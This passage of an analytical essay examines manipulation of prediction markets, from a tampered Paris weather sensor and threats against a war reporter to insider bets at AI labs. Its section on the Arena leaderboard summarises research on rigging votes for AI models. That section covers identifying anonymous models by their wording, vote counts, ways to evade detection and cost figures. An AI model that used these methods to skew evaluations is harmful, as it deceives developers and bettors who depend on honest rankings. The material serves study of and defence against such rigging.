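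Andrade almost certainly didn't collect that much. Bovada told the television station 10 Tampa Bay that it had limited the bet to $1,000, so the largest possible profit would have been $7,500. Andrade also said that friends had placed bets, and fifty people betting the maximum would have staked $50,000 in total. But according to Front Office Sports' *Offshore Sportsbook Voids Bets Linked to Super Bowl Streaker*, Bovada said it was canceling the bets of everyone it had identified as knowing about the plan. Snopes' *Did a Super Bowl ‘Streaker’ Win $374K on Prop Bet?* (2021) found little evidence for the story, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2021) found no proof.

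Bovada found irregular betting and refunded people who had bet that nobody would run onto the field. That suggests somebody bet on the plan in advance, but it doesn't show how much they staked or whether any of them kept their winnings. The stunt also advertised an adult website, so Andrade might well have done it even if nobody had been taking bets.

### A temperature sensor in Paris

Polymarket also lists daily contracts on the temperature in Paris. Payouts reportedly depended on a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France. Euronews (2026) reported that on 6 April 2026 the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, while other sources showed different temperatures. One Polymarket user had bet heavily on a reading above 21°C when most people expected 18°C, and made almost €30,000.

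A second spike followed on the evening of 15 April, according to the cryptocurrency news site DL News, though Euronews dates it to 19 April. A handful of new accounts won large bets across the two days. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that total betting on each day's contract was more than double the usual amount for Paris that month.

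Météo-France has good evidence that someone interfered with the sensor. Its technicians inspected the station and studied the data, and the agency told DL News that it had "physical findings" on one of the instruments. It then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. NPR (2026) reported that the trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

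Newspapers widely repeated the claim that someone had warmed the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer, but this is only a guess from internet forums, where people also suggested a lighter. The evidence that a bettor was responsible is stronger but still circumstantial. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that a French weather association told CNN it suspected a betting scam. The winning bets make that plausible, but in April neither the police nor Météo-France had publicly connected a particular trader to the sensor.

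If someone did tamper with the thermometer to win a bet, this was a very pure case of resolution manipulation. Warming one thermometer might take only a few minutes, even though no bettor could warm the whole of Paris by 4°C.

### Threats against a war reporter

Other contracts depend on what a journalist writes. On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside the city of Beit Shemesh, about 500 meters from the nearest homes, and that nobody was hurt. Fabian (2026), *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*, describes what happened over the following days.

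Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel on that date. Under the contract's rules, a missile that Israel intercepted did not count, even if its pieces landed and did damage. Fabian's report therefore favored Yes, and people who had bet on No wanted him to write that only fragments of an interceptor had fallen. He had footage of a very large explosion, and he understood from the Israeli military that the warhead itself had landed.

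The first emails politely asked Fabian for a correction. When he didn't make one, someone forged a message in which he appeared to agree, and the forgery spread on X. It could have helped a No holder even if the article stayed the same, by misleading other traders or whoever would rule on the contract. A journalist at another outlet then asked Fabian to change the wording on behalf of an acquaintance, without knowing why the acquaintance wanted it. After Fabian explained, the journalist confronted the acquaintance, who admitted betting on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian.

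After the weekend began, a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian a series of threats. He named Fabian's neighborhood, described his family and set deadlines. He claimed that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000, and that "we will invest no less than that to finish you". He also offered money. Fabian did not change the report and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket condemned the threats. It said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

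The attempt is well documented, since Fabian published many of the messages and The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one of the threats. Nobody has publicly established who Haim was or whether he had $900,000 at stake. The threats did not change the article, but Fabian worried that another reporter might accept a share of the winnings.

### Disputed votes on what happened

Polymarket has left disputes about whether an event took place to the holders of UMA, a digital token that anyone can buy. A user proposes an answer, and if another user challenges it, the token holders vote. The more tokens a person commits, the more their vote counts, so somebody with enough money can try to buy the ruling instead of changing the event or the evidence.

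Many traders believe that a bettor faked an outcome on Polymarket in March 2025. A contract with about $7 million in trading asked whether Donald Trump would secure a minerals deal with Ukraine by the end of the month. It settled as Yes on 25 March, although nobody had confirmed a deal. One token holder had allegedly used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes on the result, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was not what its users had expected but refused to refund them, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

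*Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* relays a less sinister explanation from an X user. Voters first commit to a sealed vote and later reveal it. According to the user, Polymarket announced that the contract wasn't ready to settle only after voters had committed, and the largest holders then revealed their Yes votes to avoid penalties. If so, the ruling resulted from carelessness by Polymarket and UMA.

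A quarter of the votes is a large share but not a majority, so the large holder needed other people to vote the same way or stay out. Proving manipulation for profit would also require evidence that this holder owned Yes shares or was working with people who did, which the vote count can't provide. No holders lost the same amount whether or not the holder manipulated the vote for profit.

Token holders had made disputed rulings before. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* lists arguments over whether searchers had "found" the OceanGate submarine, whether Barron Trump was involved in a cryptocurrency, and who had won Venezuela's election. Honest voters could have disagreed about all of these questions, so an unpopular ruling on a badly worded contract is weak evidence that anyone bought the ruling.

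### How common is it?

The known cases differ in their targets, but somebody left a visible trace in every one.

| Case | Target | How it came to light | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl, 2021 | The event | The pitch invader boasted about his bet | That he won any money |
| Bitcoin contracts, 2026 | A price that was both event and measurement | Polymarket's trading records are public | Who placed the Bitcoin orders |
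| Paris temperature, 2026 | The measurement | Other temperature data disagreed | Who tampered with the sensor, and how |
| Iranian missile, 2026 | The news report | The reporter published the threats | Who sent them, and how much they had bet |
| Ukraine minerals deal, 2025 | The ruling | Observers traced the votes to three wallets | That the large voter had bet on Yes |

A careful manipulator would avoid most of these mistakes. If a reporter secretly took money to change one sentence, or an engineer delayed a launch by a week with a reasonable excuse, outsiders would probably never find out. The exposed cases are therefore weak evidence of how many people got away with it.

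The list may also exaggerate the problem. Andrade's $375,000 win became famous although it probably never happened, and traders who lose a disputed contract have an obvious reason to say that someone cheated. Nobody knows how many contracts could have been manipulated in similar ways but settled honestly, so a handful of cases can't show how often traders exploit such opportunities.

The Bitcoin study comes closest to answering this question, because Dai and colleagues could compare thousands of nearly identical contracts, which isn't possible for a contract on a single election or product launch. But they chose to flag the most lopsided tenth of the Bitcoin contracts, so that share isn't an estimate of how many contracts traders manipulated.

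Their later data allow a rough estimate of how many contracts were wrongly labeled as manipulated. Between 20 May and 6 August 2026, 10.3 percent of contracts passed the same threshold. From 14 August to 31 October, when the contract settled on an average price and a final push no longer changed who won, 6.2 percent passed it. If those were ordinary bursts of trading, and such bursts were equally common in the earlier period, about six in ten of the contracts labeled as manipulated before the change had not been manipulated. That would leave deliberate pushes in about 4 percent of all contracts in the earlier period, plus any too small to pass the threshold.

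## How exposed are betting markets on AI?

The five-minute Bitcoin contract was easy to manipulate because a single price reading settled it and anyone with enough money could move that price. Outsiders can also move the ranking that settles the busiest betting market on AI, which comes from a website where the public votes for the better of two answers. Most other AI contracts depend on decisions inside a few companies, where some employees have a great deal of influence and outsiders have little.

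### What people can bet on

Every month Polymarket lists a contract on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), trading in these contracts came to $36.3 million in December 2025, $22.3 million in June 2026 and $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's monthly contracts name individual models instead of companies, and drew only about $97,000 in October.

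These totals overstate how much anyone could win, because they count every resale of the same share. Long shots can also account for much of the trading. Of the $29 million traded on Polymarket's January 2026 contract, $7.5 million was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that didn't win, according to the market listings on Accrue.

More specialized contracts attract far less money. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* showed $89,000 in trading by 378 people, and its *Best AI model on June 20?*, a contract on the top model that day, had drawn $8,000. Contracts on company events, such as Anthropic's stock-market debut, fall between these and the larger markets, at about $319,000.

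People also bet on release dates. Under *MODELRELEASE*, Kalshi's contract terms for these bets, the AI company itself is the resolution source. A closed beta doesn't count as a release, but a launch to only some paying members does. A product manager could therefore probably settle the contract by choosing whether to give early access to 500 invited testers or 500 paying subscribers.

| Contract | Who could change the result | What it would take |
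|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked company or model | Members of the public | Hundreds or thousands of false votes that get past the site's checks |
| Top-ranked company or model | The leaderboard's staff | Changing a few votes, or the timing of an update |
| A model reaching a set score | Voters and the leaderboard's staff | One reading above the threshold before the deadline |
| Release by a set date | Staff who can approve or hold up a launch | Moving the launch by a day or two near the deadline |
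| Valuation at a stock-market debut | Directors, bankers and large investors | Changing a deal worth billions of dollars |

### How Arena ranks the models

Both platforms settle their monthly contracts on the text leaderboard of Arena, formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. If two models have scores a and b, the method puts the chance that voters prefer the first at

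1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points and its sister model Argon had 1,528. By this formula, Carbon should win about 51.6 percent of its contests with Argon, so a small change in the votes could reverse their order.

Whether Carbon or Argon ranks first would matter on Kalshi, where they are separate bets, but not on Polymarket, where Google wins either way. Google had the top three models that day, so anyone rigging the Polymarket contract would have had to lift another company's model above all three. Traders put Google's chance of winning at 97.25 percent.

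Polymarket checks the leaderboard at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. If models share the top rank, the higher score wins. Under the January 2026 terms, if the scores also matched, the company that came first in the alphabet won. That rule could encourage cheating, since Anthropic would need only to tie with Google. The terms in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* use alphabetical order only after comparing any unrounded scores behind the published ones, and two models will almost never match to several decimal places.

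Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release, and sets its check at 10 a.m. If Arena added a strong new model at 11 a.m. on the last day, the model could win on Polymarket and have no effect on Kalshi. An Arena staff member who schedules such updates therefore has advance knowledge of the result and some control over it.

Voters can't use the fixed hour in the same way. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Arena gives old and new votes equal weight. A burst of votes in the last ten seconds would therefore barely move an established model's score. Anyone rigging the vote would have to start days or weeks earlier, which gives Arena more time to notice.

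New models are more vulnerable to false votes because they have few votes overall. Polymarket has listed a contract on the score of xAI's next model at its Arena debut, checked at noon after the release, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI Model*. A few hundred false votes could affect that score much more than the score of a model with 50,000 votes.

Contracts on a set score are also vulnerable to changes in Arena's scale. Bradley-Terry measures only the differences between models, so adding 20 points to every score would fit the votes equally well. Arena has to choose a reference point for the scale, and by changing it, Arena could push a model past 1,550 without the model getting any better.

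### How many false votes would it take?

To rig the ranking, someone first has to work out which anonymous model wrote which answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this easy. Asking "Who are you?" identified the model's family more than 90 percent of the time, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name. So they gave 22 models the same prompt, collected 50 answers from each, and trained a simple program to recognize each model by its choice of words. With well-chosen prompts, the program identified most models correctly more than 95 percent of the time.

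They then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes from Arena. The attacker voted for the target model whenever it seemed to be in the pair, and otherwise didn't vote. Because the site pairs models more or less at random, most attempts were wasted.

| Goal | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Move the leader down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Move second place up to first | 696 | 45,000 |
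| Move fifth place up to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced the waste by voting on every pair. If the target is just behind model B, a vote for model C over B helps the target by lowering B's score, even though the target wasn't in the contest. With 20,000 votes, this lifted several models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for an attacker who rigged only the target's own contests. But those models started at around 92nd place. A bettor usually needs a model to take first place, which is harder than climbing ten places in the middle of the table.

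Fleisig and colleagues tested further methods on a public sample of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. One is to write every prompt in a language that the target model handles unusually well, and then vote honestly. This would be hard to police because the votes reflect real preferences and the rigger doesn't have to identify any of the models. Another is to enter near-copies of a model that usually loses to the target but often beats the target's rivals. Ten such copies lifted one model from 19th place to 4th. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, but models already in second to fourth place were harder to move.

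*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports an even smaller number. In a sample of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three changed the top model, as did adding nine. This is little evidence of what an ordinary visitor could do, because a visitor can't reverse other people's votes or choose which models appear. In the Arena sample for models that interpret images, adding votes equal to 5 percent of the total didn't change the leader. People with access to Arena's database are a greater concern, because they might need to alter only a few records in a very close race.

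Models with many votes are harder to move in the rankings, so rigging should get harder as Arena collects more votes. If the number of false votes needed grows in proportion to the total, tripling the 1.7 million votes in the simulation would raise that number from 696 to about 2,000. Fleisig and colleagues count about 300 models on the live site, compared with 129 in the data from early 2025, so each one now comes up less often. If Arena paired them evenly, casting 2,000 false votes would take about 300,000 prompts. But Arena tends to show new models more often, and rigging the rank of a newcomer near the top could take far fewer prompts.

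### What Arena has done about it

Huang and colleagues reported the problem to Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defenses. By January 2025 the site had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for spotting malicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. All these studies ran their attacks on stored votes, so their totals include only votes that count. Someone rigging the live site would have to cast more votes, depending on how many the checks block.

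Some of the proposed defenses are easy to get around. One is a statistical test that flags accounts whose votes differ too much from other people's. A rigger can evade this test by looking up the public ranking and voting for the higher-placed model whenever the target isn't involved. Min and colleagues found that casting about 20 percent normal votes cut the detection rate for one of their rigging methods to 20 percent and gave up less than 15 percent of the gain in rank. Their methods also still raised the target by six places or more when they threw out improbable votes.

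Huang and colleagues suggest showing each user slightly altered scores, so that a rigger who copies them stands out. Larger alterations catch more riggers but distort the ranking for everyone else. That would be especially awkward for a betting market, because bettors are paid according to the published ranking.

None of these studies documents a real attempt to rig Arena for a bet. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard for any reason. That is only mildly reassuring, since the heaviest betting came later.

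### Would the bet pay for the rigging?

Suppose a challenger's shares cost 20 cents two weeks before the check. A rigger slowly buys 50,000, paying 25 cents on average because the purchases push the price up. If the false votes raise the challenger's chance of winning to 60 percent, the expected profit is 50,000 × (0.60 − 0.25), or $17,500, before subtracting the cost of the votes.

That cost depends heavily on the defenses. With none in place, Huang and colleagues estimate it at about $440, nearly all of it for training the program that recognizes the target. With limits on each account, it becomes

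(number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of prompts × cost per prompt) + cost of the program.

Suppose an account costs 50 cents and can submit 100 prompts before raising suspicion, and solving a reCAPTCHA costs a fifth of a cent. The 45,000 prompts needed to move second place to first would then cost $315. The whole attack would cost about $755, which makes the bet very attractive.

A stronger defense is to ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing a new prompt, and a program to recognize the answers to it, costs about $2.20. For 45,000 prompts, the total would be $99,000, far more than the bet would earn. But Min and colleagues trained a single program that named the right model out of 25 about 79 percent of the time on prompts it hadn't been trained on. Someone rigging the votes could use such a program to avoid most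 of the $99,000.

Riggers can also win only as much as other people will bet against them. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* listed only about $8,000 in liquidity, or standing offers to trade, on the favorite. Winnings from the small daily contracts could hardly cover the cost of a serious attack. Winnings from the monthly company contract might, especially if the same false votes also won bets on Kalshi.

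A new release can still undo all the rigger's work. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and six days later it was third on the leaderboard. A rigger who had spent two weeks lifting another company's model into first place could have suddenly lost the lead.

Rigging Arena for a bet therefore looks possible but unreliable. A lab has a much stronger motive than a bettor to rig it, since rankings affect publicity, funding and sales. A lab also has better means, because Huang and colleagues note that a company can recognize its own model almost perfectly by logging the model's answers or hiding a watermark in them. Bettors could lose money to this kind of rigging even if nobody at the lab had placed a bet.

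### Bets by insiders

The evidence of insider trading on AI companies is much stronger than the evidence of rigging. According to the Wired report on Slashdot, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff in an internal message about the dismissal mentioned earlier. OpenAI has not named the employee or disclosed the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets were on its own products.

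The same report describes a wider search by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The company looked at signs such as account age, trading history and bet size. The events included the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

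That cluster is hard to explain as luck. But the wallets could have belonged to one person or to thirteen, and some owners might have been outsiders who heard a rumor. The other flagged positions are weaker evidence, because a lucky stranger who opens an account and makes one large bet would look much like an insider. Nobody has publicly linked the dismissed employee to any of these wallets.

Another flagged bet came two days after OpenAI's board removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000, and never traded with that wallet again. Someone close to the negotiations could have known how they were going, but millions of people were also reading about them in the news.

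The Google case is better documented, though the charges are still allegations. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that the engineer bet on 25 outcomes in Google's "Year in Search", its annual summary of what people searched for. Prosecutors allege that he looked up the 2025 results with an internal tool in October and November 2025. None of these bets was on an AI release, and the charges don't establish whether he made others that were. The case is relevant to AI contracts because it shows that someone at an AI company could turn internal data into a large profit, but it isn't an example of cheating on such a contract.

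Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to praise such bets for the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. An insider who buys Yes before a launch does move the price closer to the truth, at the expense of whoever sold the shares. But his argument doesn't cover an insider who changes the launch date to suit the bet.

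### Knowing the date and choosing it

None of these cases shows anyone doing that. Nobody has shown that the bets changed the browser's launch date or the search rankings. The timing of the browser bets also fits someone knowing the launch date better than someone choosing it. Forty hours before a launch, the company has usually settled its plans, and a tip about the date is worth a lot. Someone who could choose the date would make more money by buying weeks earlier, before other traders expected the launch.

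A well-timed bet is not enough to prove that someone manipulated an outcome. If an employee bet against a launch happening by a certain date and then raised a weak objection that postponed it, the blockchain would show the employee's No shares, but only the company's internal records would show the objection. Public trading data are therefore much better for detecting trades based on inside knowledge than for detecting manipulation.

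At Lab X, far more people know the launch date than can change it. The designer of the launch page knows it, as do outside testers, the public relations agency and journalists who have agreed to hold the story. The people who can also change it include the executives who set the date, the release manager who runs the final checklist, a safety tester who can ask for another week, and the engineer who decides whether a fault is serious enough to stop the launch.

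A ban on trading by the resolution source's employees covers a lab's whole staff when the contract is on a release date, because the lab is the source. For a leaderboard contract, the source is Arena, and the rules in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* bar a lab employee only if they hold important non-public information.

### The money outside the market

Companies have much larger reasons than any bet to release a model early or late. If a lab takes in $10 billion a year and expects a new model to raise sales by 2 percent, each week of delay costs it nearly $4 million in sales. That is about twice the $1.95 million traded on Polymarket and Kalshi's November 2026 model contracts combined, as of 24 November. Releasing a faulty model could cost even more.

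The gap is even wider for a stock-market debut. One percent of a $1.6 trillion valuation is $16 billion, about 50,000 times the total trading on Polymarket's Anthropic contract. Anyone able to move the valuation would earn far more by owning the shares than by betting.

But an employee doesn't bear the company's losses. An engineer who delays the launch by a week to win $20,000 costs Lab X $4 million, but she loses nothing herself unless someone finds out. The commercial stakes protect the contract indirectly, because managers watch an important launch closely and will question a long delay. They are less likely to question a one-day delay, which can be enough to change the outcome of a contract that ends at the close of the month.

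## Can a bet shift a public forecast, and can the shifted forecast change events?

An outside bettor can't delay a launch directly, as an engineer at Lab X can, but anyone with money can move a contract's price, and the people who control the event may see that price and react to it. This works only if the price change survives the trades of everyone who thinks the new price is wrong, and only if someone with power over the event takes the price seriously. In small markets, such price changes can last at least two months. It is much less certain that they affect events.

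### Random bets on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran the first large field experiment on price manipulation. They randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold, where most people trade in a play currency called mana, to three groups. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they raised the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by five in another, and left the third alone. AI was the most common subject, with 103 markets.

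Because the bets were random, they contained no information about the events. If other traders had fully reversed the price changes, the markets where bets had raised the price and those where bets had lowered it would soon have had the same average price again.

| Time since the bets | Gap between the raised and lowered groups |
|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
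| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Prices moved a quarter of the way back in the first week, but only another 6 percent of the way over the next three weeks.

Traders who think the new price is wrong will bet against it, but each will risk only a limited amount, and some may take the change as a sign that another trader has information they lack. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, even when traders learned nothing from the price, it moved only 40 percent of the way back with 11 traders and 82 percent with 61. When traders believed the price completely, it didn't move back at all.

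The real markets differed in roughly the way the simulations predicted. Within a week, prices went 33 percent of the way back in markets with more traders than the median, and 17 percent in the others. The gap after a week was 4.9 points in markets with recent trading and 8.1 points in those with little. Prices went 47 percent of the way back when the same question appeared on Metaculus, a site that collects probability forecasts without any betting, compared with 23 percent when it didn't. That difference could be chance, since only about 9 percent of the markets had a matching Metaculus question, but it makes sense that traders are harder to mislead when they can look up another forecast.

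Traders might be more careful with real money. Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that people could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of them, with pushes of four points. After six days, the gap had shrunk from 8 points to 4.6. It shrank faster than in the play-money markets, but the real-money markets were also busier. Each push cost $15.72 on average.

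The 817 markets were all small, with an average of 27 traders when the experiment began. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a five-point push would have cost more than 200 mana, worth $2 in donations to charity. They suspect that an equal push might last even longer in a large market, because it would be expensive to undo and would look more like an informed bet. But large markets also attract professional traders with the money to correct a mistake, and nobody has run the experiment there. A determined manipulator could also bet repeatedly on the same contract, which Rasooly and Rozzi did not do.

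### Why earlier pushes faded

Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that the effects of manipulation fade quickly. In an experiment published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on horses at racetracks and canceled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Racetrack bettors see similar races every day and probably agree fairly closely on what the odds should be, so they notice unusual odds. Camerer also withdrew his money, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in the market.

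The economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tried something closer to the Manifold experiment. They made 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election, and prices soon recovered. But with so few bets, they could easily have missed an effect of a few points that lasted for weeks. They also studied attempts to manipulate election betting in the early twentieth century. It is hard to tell how well those attempts succeeded, because nobody knows what the prices would have been otherwise.

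In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a bonus for higher prices. The bonus did not make prices less accurate, because the other traders adjusted for the distortion. But those traders knew that manipulators were present, whereas Manifold's traders had no reason to suspect that two economists were betting at random.

Manipulators sometimes succeed even in the laboratory. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, describe a 2013 experiment by Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter in which manipulators made prices useless as forecasts. Inexperienced observers who relied on those prices did worse than they would have by guessing, because their forecasts tended to favor the wrong outcome.

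These results are compatible. A bet's effect on the price fades quickly when many traders have a firm idea of the right price and enough money to act on it. The effect lasts when there are few traders and the price is the main evidence anyone has. Many contracts on AI fit the second case because outsiders know little about a lab's plans.

### A $7 million bet on Romney

One trader held down a price in a large market. On the betting exchange Intrade, traders exchanged 7.6 million contracts on Barack Obama and Mitt Romney before the 2012 US presidential election. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2014) examined every trade and found that a single account supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney and lost almost $6.9 million.

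On the afternoon of Election Day 2012, somebody on Intrade was offering to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices equivalent to a 28 to 30 percent chance, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71 percent. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 71 percent first had to buy all the Obama contracts on offer. His price rose on Betfair, a rival exchange, but stayed near 70 percent on Intrade for hours.

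According to the trading records, most of these offers came from the account that lost $6.9 million. Its owner spent more than $375,000 between 7:30 p.m. and about 9 p.m., stopping just as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state still voting. Obama's price immediately jumped to the Betfair level.

The timing suggests a political motive, such as keeping Romney's supporters hopeful enough to vote. Rothschild and Sethi also considered two innocent explanations. The trader might have thought Romney would win, but could then have bought Romney contracts for less on Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi could not rule out this explanation, because a US resident would have had trouble using Betfair. The trader might also have been insuring other investments against an Obama victory. That seems unlikely, since the stock market hardly reacted to changes in the candidates' chances that year.

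Large bettors often believe in their bets. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won. An observer could not have told from the price alone whether the trader was manipulating the market or had a strong opinion.

A second forecast does not always correct the first. Traders could see Betfair's price all day in 2012, but they couldn't get new money onto Intrade fast enough to use up the large block of offers there. Betfair's price did help people who only wanted to know who was winning. Social media users spotted the odd prices, and Rothschild and Sethi doubt that the trader achieved any political goal.

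How rich does a manipulator have to be? The simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* pit one large trader against 100 small ones. If the small traders are right on average, the price settles at an error equal to

(the large trader's share of all the money) × (the error in the large trader's valuation).

The study found a meaningful distortion only when the large trader had about 40 percent of the money. But that trader valued the contract just ten points too high, which made the price wrong by about four points. By the same formula, a trader with 10 percent of the money could cause an equal error by valuing the contract 40 points too high, so the 40 percent figure offers little protection against a manipulator willing to lose money. When the other traders based their beliefs entirely on the market price, errors took longer to disappear and the price swung back and forth.

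### Faking an insider's bet

A manipulator with less money can try to get other traders to move the price. In *Guessing Games*, Sethi notes that some Polymarket users look for wallets that seem to belong to insiders so they can copy the bets. A trader with no inside knowledge could open a new wallet, make a large and oddly specific bet, and wait for imitators to drive up the price. The trader could then use a second wallet to bet the other way.

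On 14 January 2026 a new account spent more than $40,000 on Yes shares, which would pay out if the United States struck Iran that day. It paid an average of 15.6 cents a share. The price rose as high as 55 cents while the account was buying, but no attack came and the shares became worthless. If the same person had used another wallet to buy No shares while Yes cost 45 cents, each No share would have made a profit of 45 cents, and about 90,000 of them would have covered the loss.

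There is no evidence that this second wallet existed. Sethi thinks the trader quite likely heard about a real attack and missed the news that it had been called off. But the trick would work equally well in markets on AI releases, where traders have seen new wallets make suspiciously good bets on OpenAI's launches and so have a reason to copy the next such bet.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

Prices can affect events only if people respond to them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He described a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumor that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

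The rumor is powerful because each depositor's best choice depends on what the others do. If everyone else is withdrawing, even a depositor who knows the rumor was false has good reason to withdraw too. A published forecast can have the same effect, as in Oesterheld and colleagues' newspaper example, but it has little influence on a decision one person makes for private reasons.

Merton also pointed out that a prophecy can defeat itself. Suppose a bettor pushes the price of a bet that Lab X will release a model in June down to 20 cents. An important customer might see the price and sign with a rival, which could lead the lab to postpone the launch. Or the price might alarm the chief executive into assigning more engineers, so that the model comes out on time. The bettor can't be sure whether the low price will make a June release less likely or more likely.

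Even if a bet makes an event more likely, the bettor may earn very little from the change. Suppose each percentage point added to the price raises the real chance of a release by a tenth of a point. If a bet raises the price by five points and three-quarters of that increase remains, as it did after a week on Manifold, the chance of a release rises by about 0.375 points. That adds about $75 to the value of 20,000 Yes shares. The same change is worth about $37,500 to a company that would gain $10 million from the release. People who try to influence events through prices are therefore likely to have a stake outside the market.

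### When managers learn from prices

Companies sometimes look at market prices before making decisions. In *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (2008), the economists Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel used a model of trading in a company's shares to show how a trader with no information can profit from this.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 without a new factory and $120 with it. A trader who knows nothing about the factory's prospects borrows shares and sells them for an average of $115, which pushes the price down. The directors can't tell that the seller is uninformed, so they assume that well-informed investors doubt the factory, and they cancel it. The shares fall to $100, and the trader buys back the borrowed ones for a profit of $15 each.

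In this model, a trader can profit this way only by selling shares. A trader who buys shares might persuade the directors to build a factory that isn't worth building, but this would reduce the value of the trader's own shares.

Prediction markets lack that protection, because a contract pays according to whether an event happens, even if the event is bad for the company. Suppose Lab X's executives take a high price on "Lab X releases a video model this year" as a sign that customers want one. A bettor who buys Yes and persuades them to release it wins the bet even if the product loses money.

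The executives might also ignore the price. Choo and colleagues tested this in a laboratory market with eight traders and four managers. In each round, one of three possible situations was true. Half the traders learned that one of the situations was false, and the other half learned that another was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true one. The managers saw only the trading prices, then voted for one of three policies or a safe option. The policy that matched the true situation earned each manager 400 tokens, either of the others cost 400, and the safe option paid 100. With these payoffs, a manager should follow the market if it is right more than 62.5 percent of the time.

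In some rounds, two of the traders stood to earn 1,000 tokens if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. The highest price pointed to the truth in more than 90 percent of rounds without these manipulators. When they were present, it pointed to the truth in 75 percent of rounds if everyone knew they were there, and in 68 percent if people knew only that there was an even chance they were. Managers who always followed the highest price would still have earned about 200 tokens a round in the first case and 144 in the second. But managers often ignored the highest price or voted against it, and on average earned less than the 100 tokens they could have earned by always choosing the safe option.

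In rounds where manipulators might have been present but weren't, suspicion led managers to give up 37 percent of what they could have gained from choosing the right policy. Distrust can protect a company from some manipulation, but it also deprives the company of much of the benefit of an honest market. Distrust alone might serve a manipulator who wants a rival to make worse decisions.

### Election odds and turnout

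Elections are one of the most thoroughly studied cases of forecasts affecting events. Candidates and broadcasters now treat betting odds as news. Breen reports in *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* that CNN uses Kalshi's odds in its election coverage. Eric Swalwell, then running for governor of California, cited his lead in the prediction markets as a reason to support him. Nothing suggests that he manipulated them, but a campaign might want to manipulate the markets so that it could cite such a lead.

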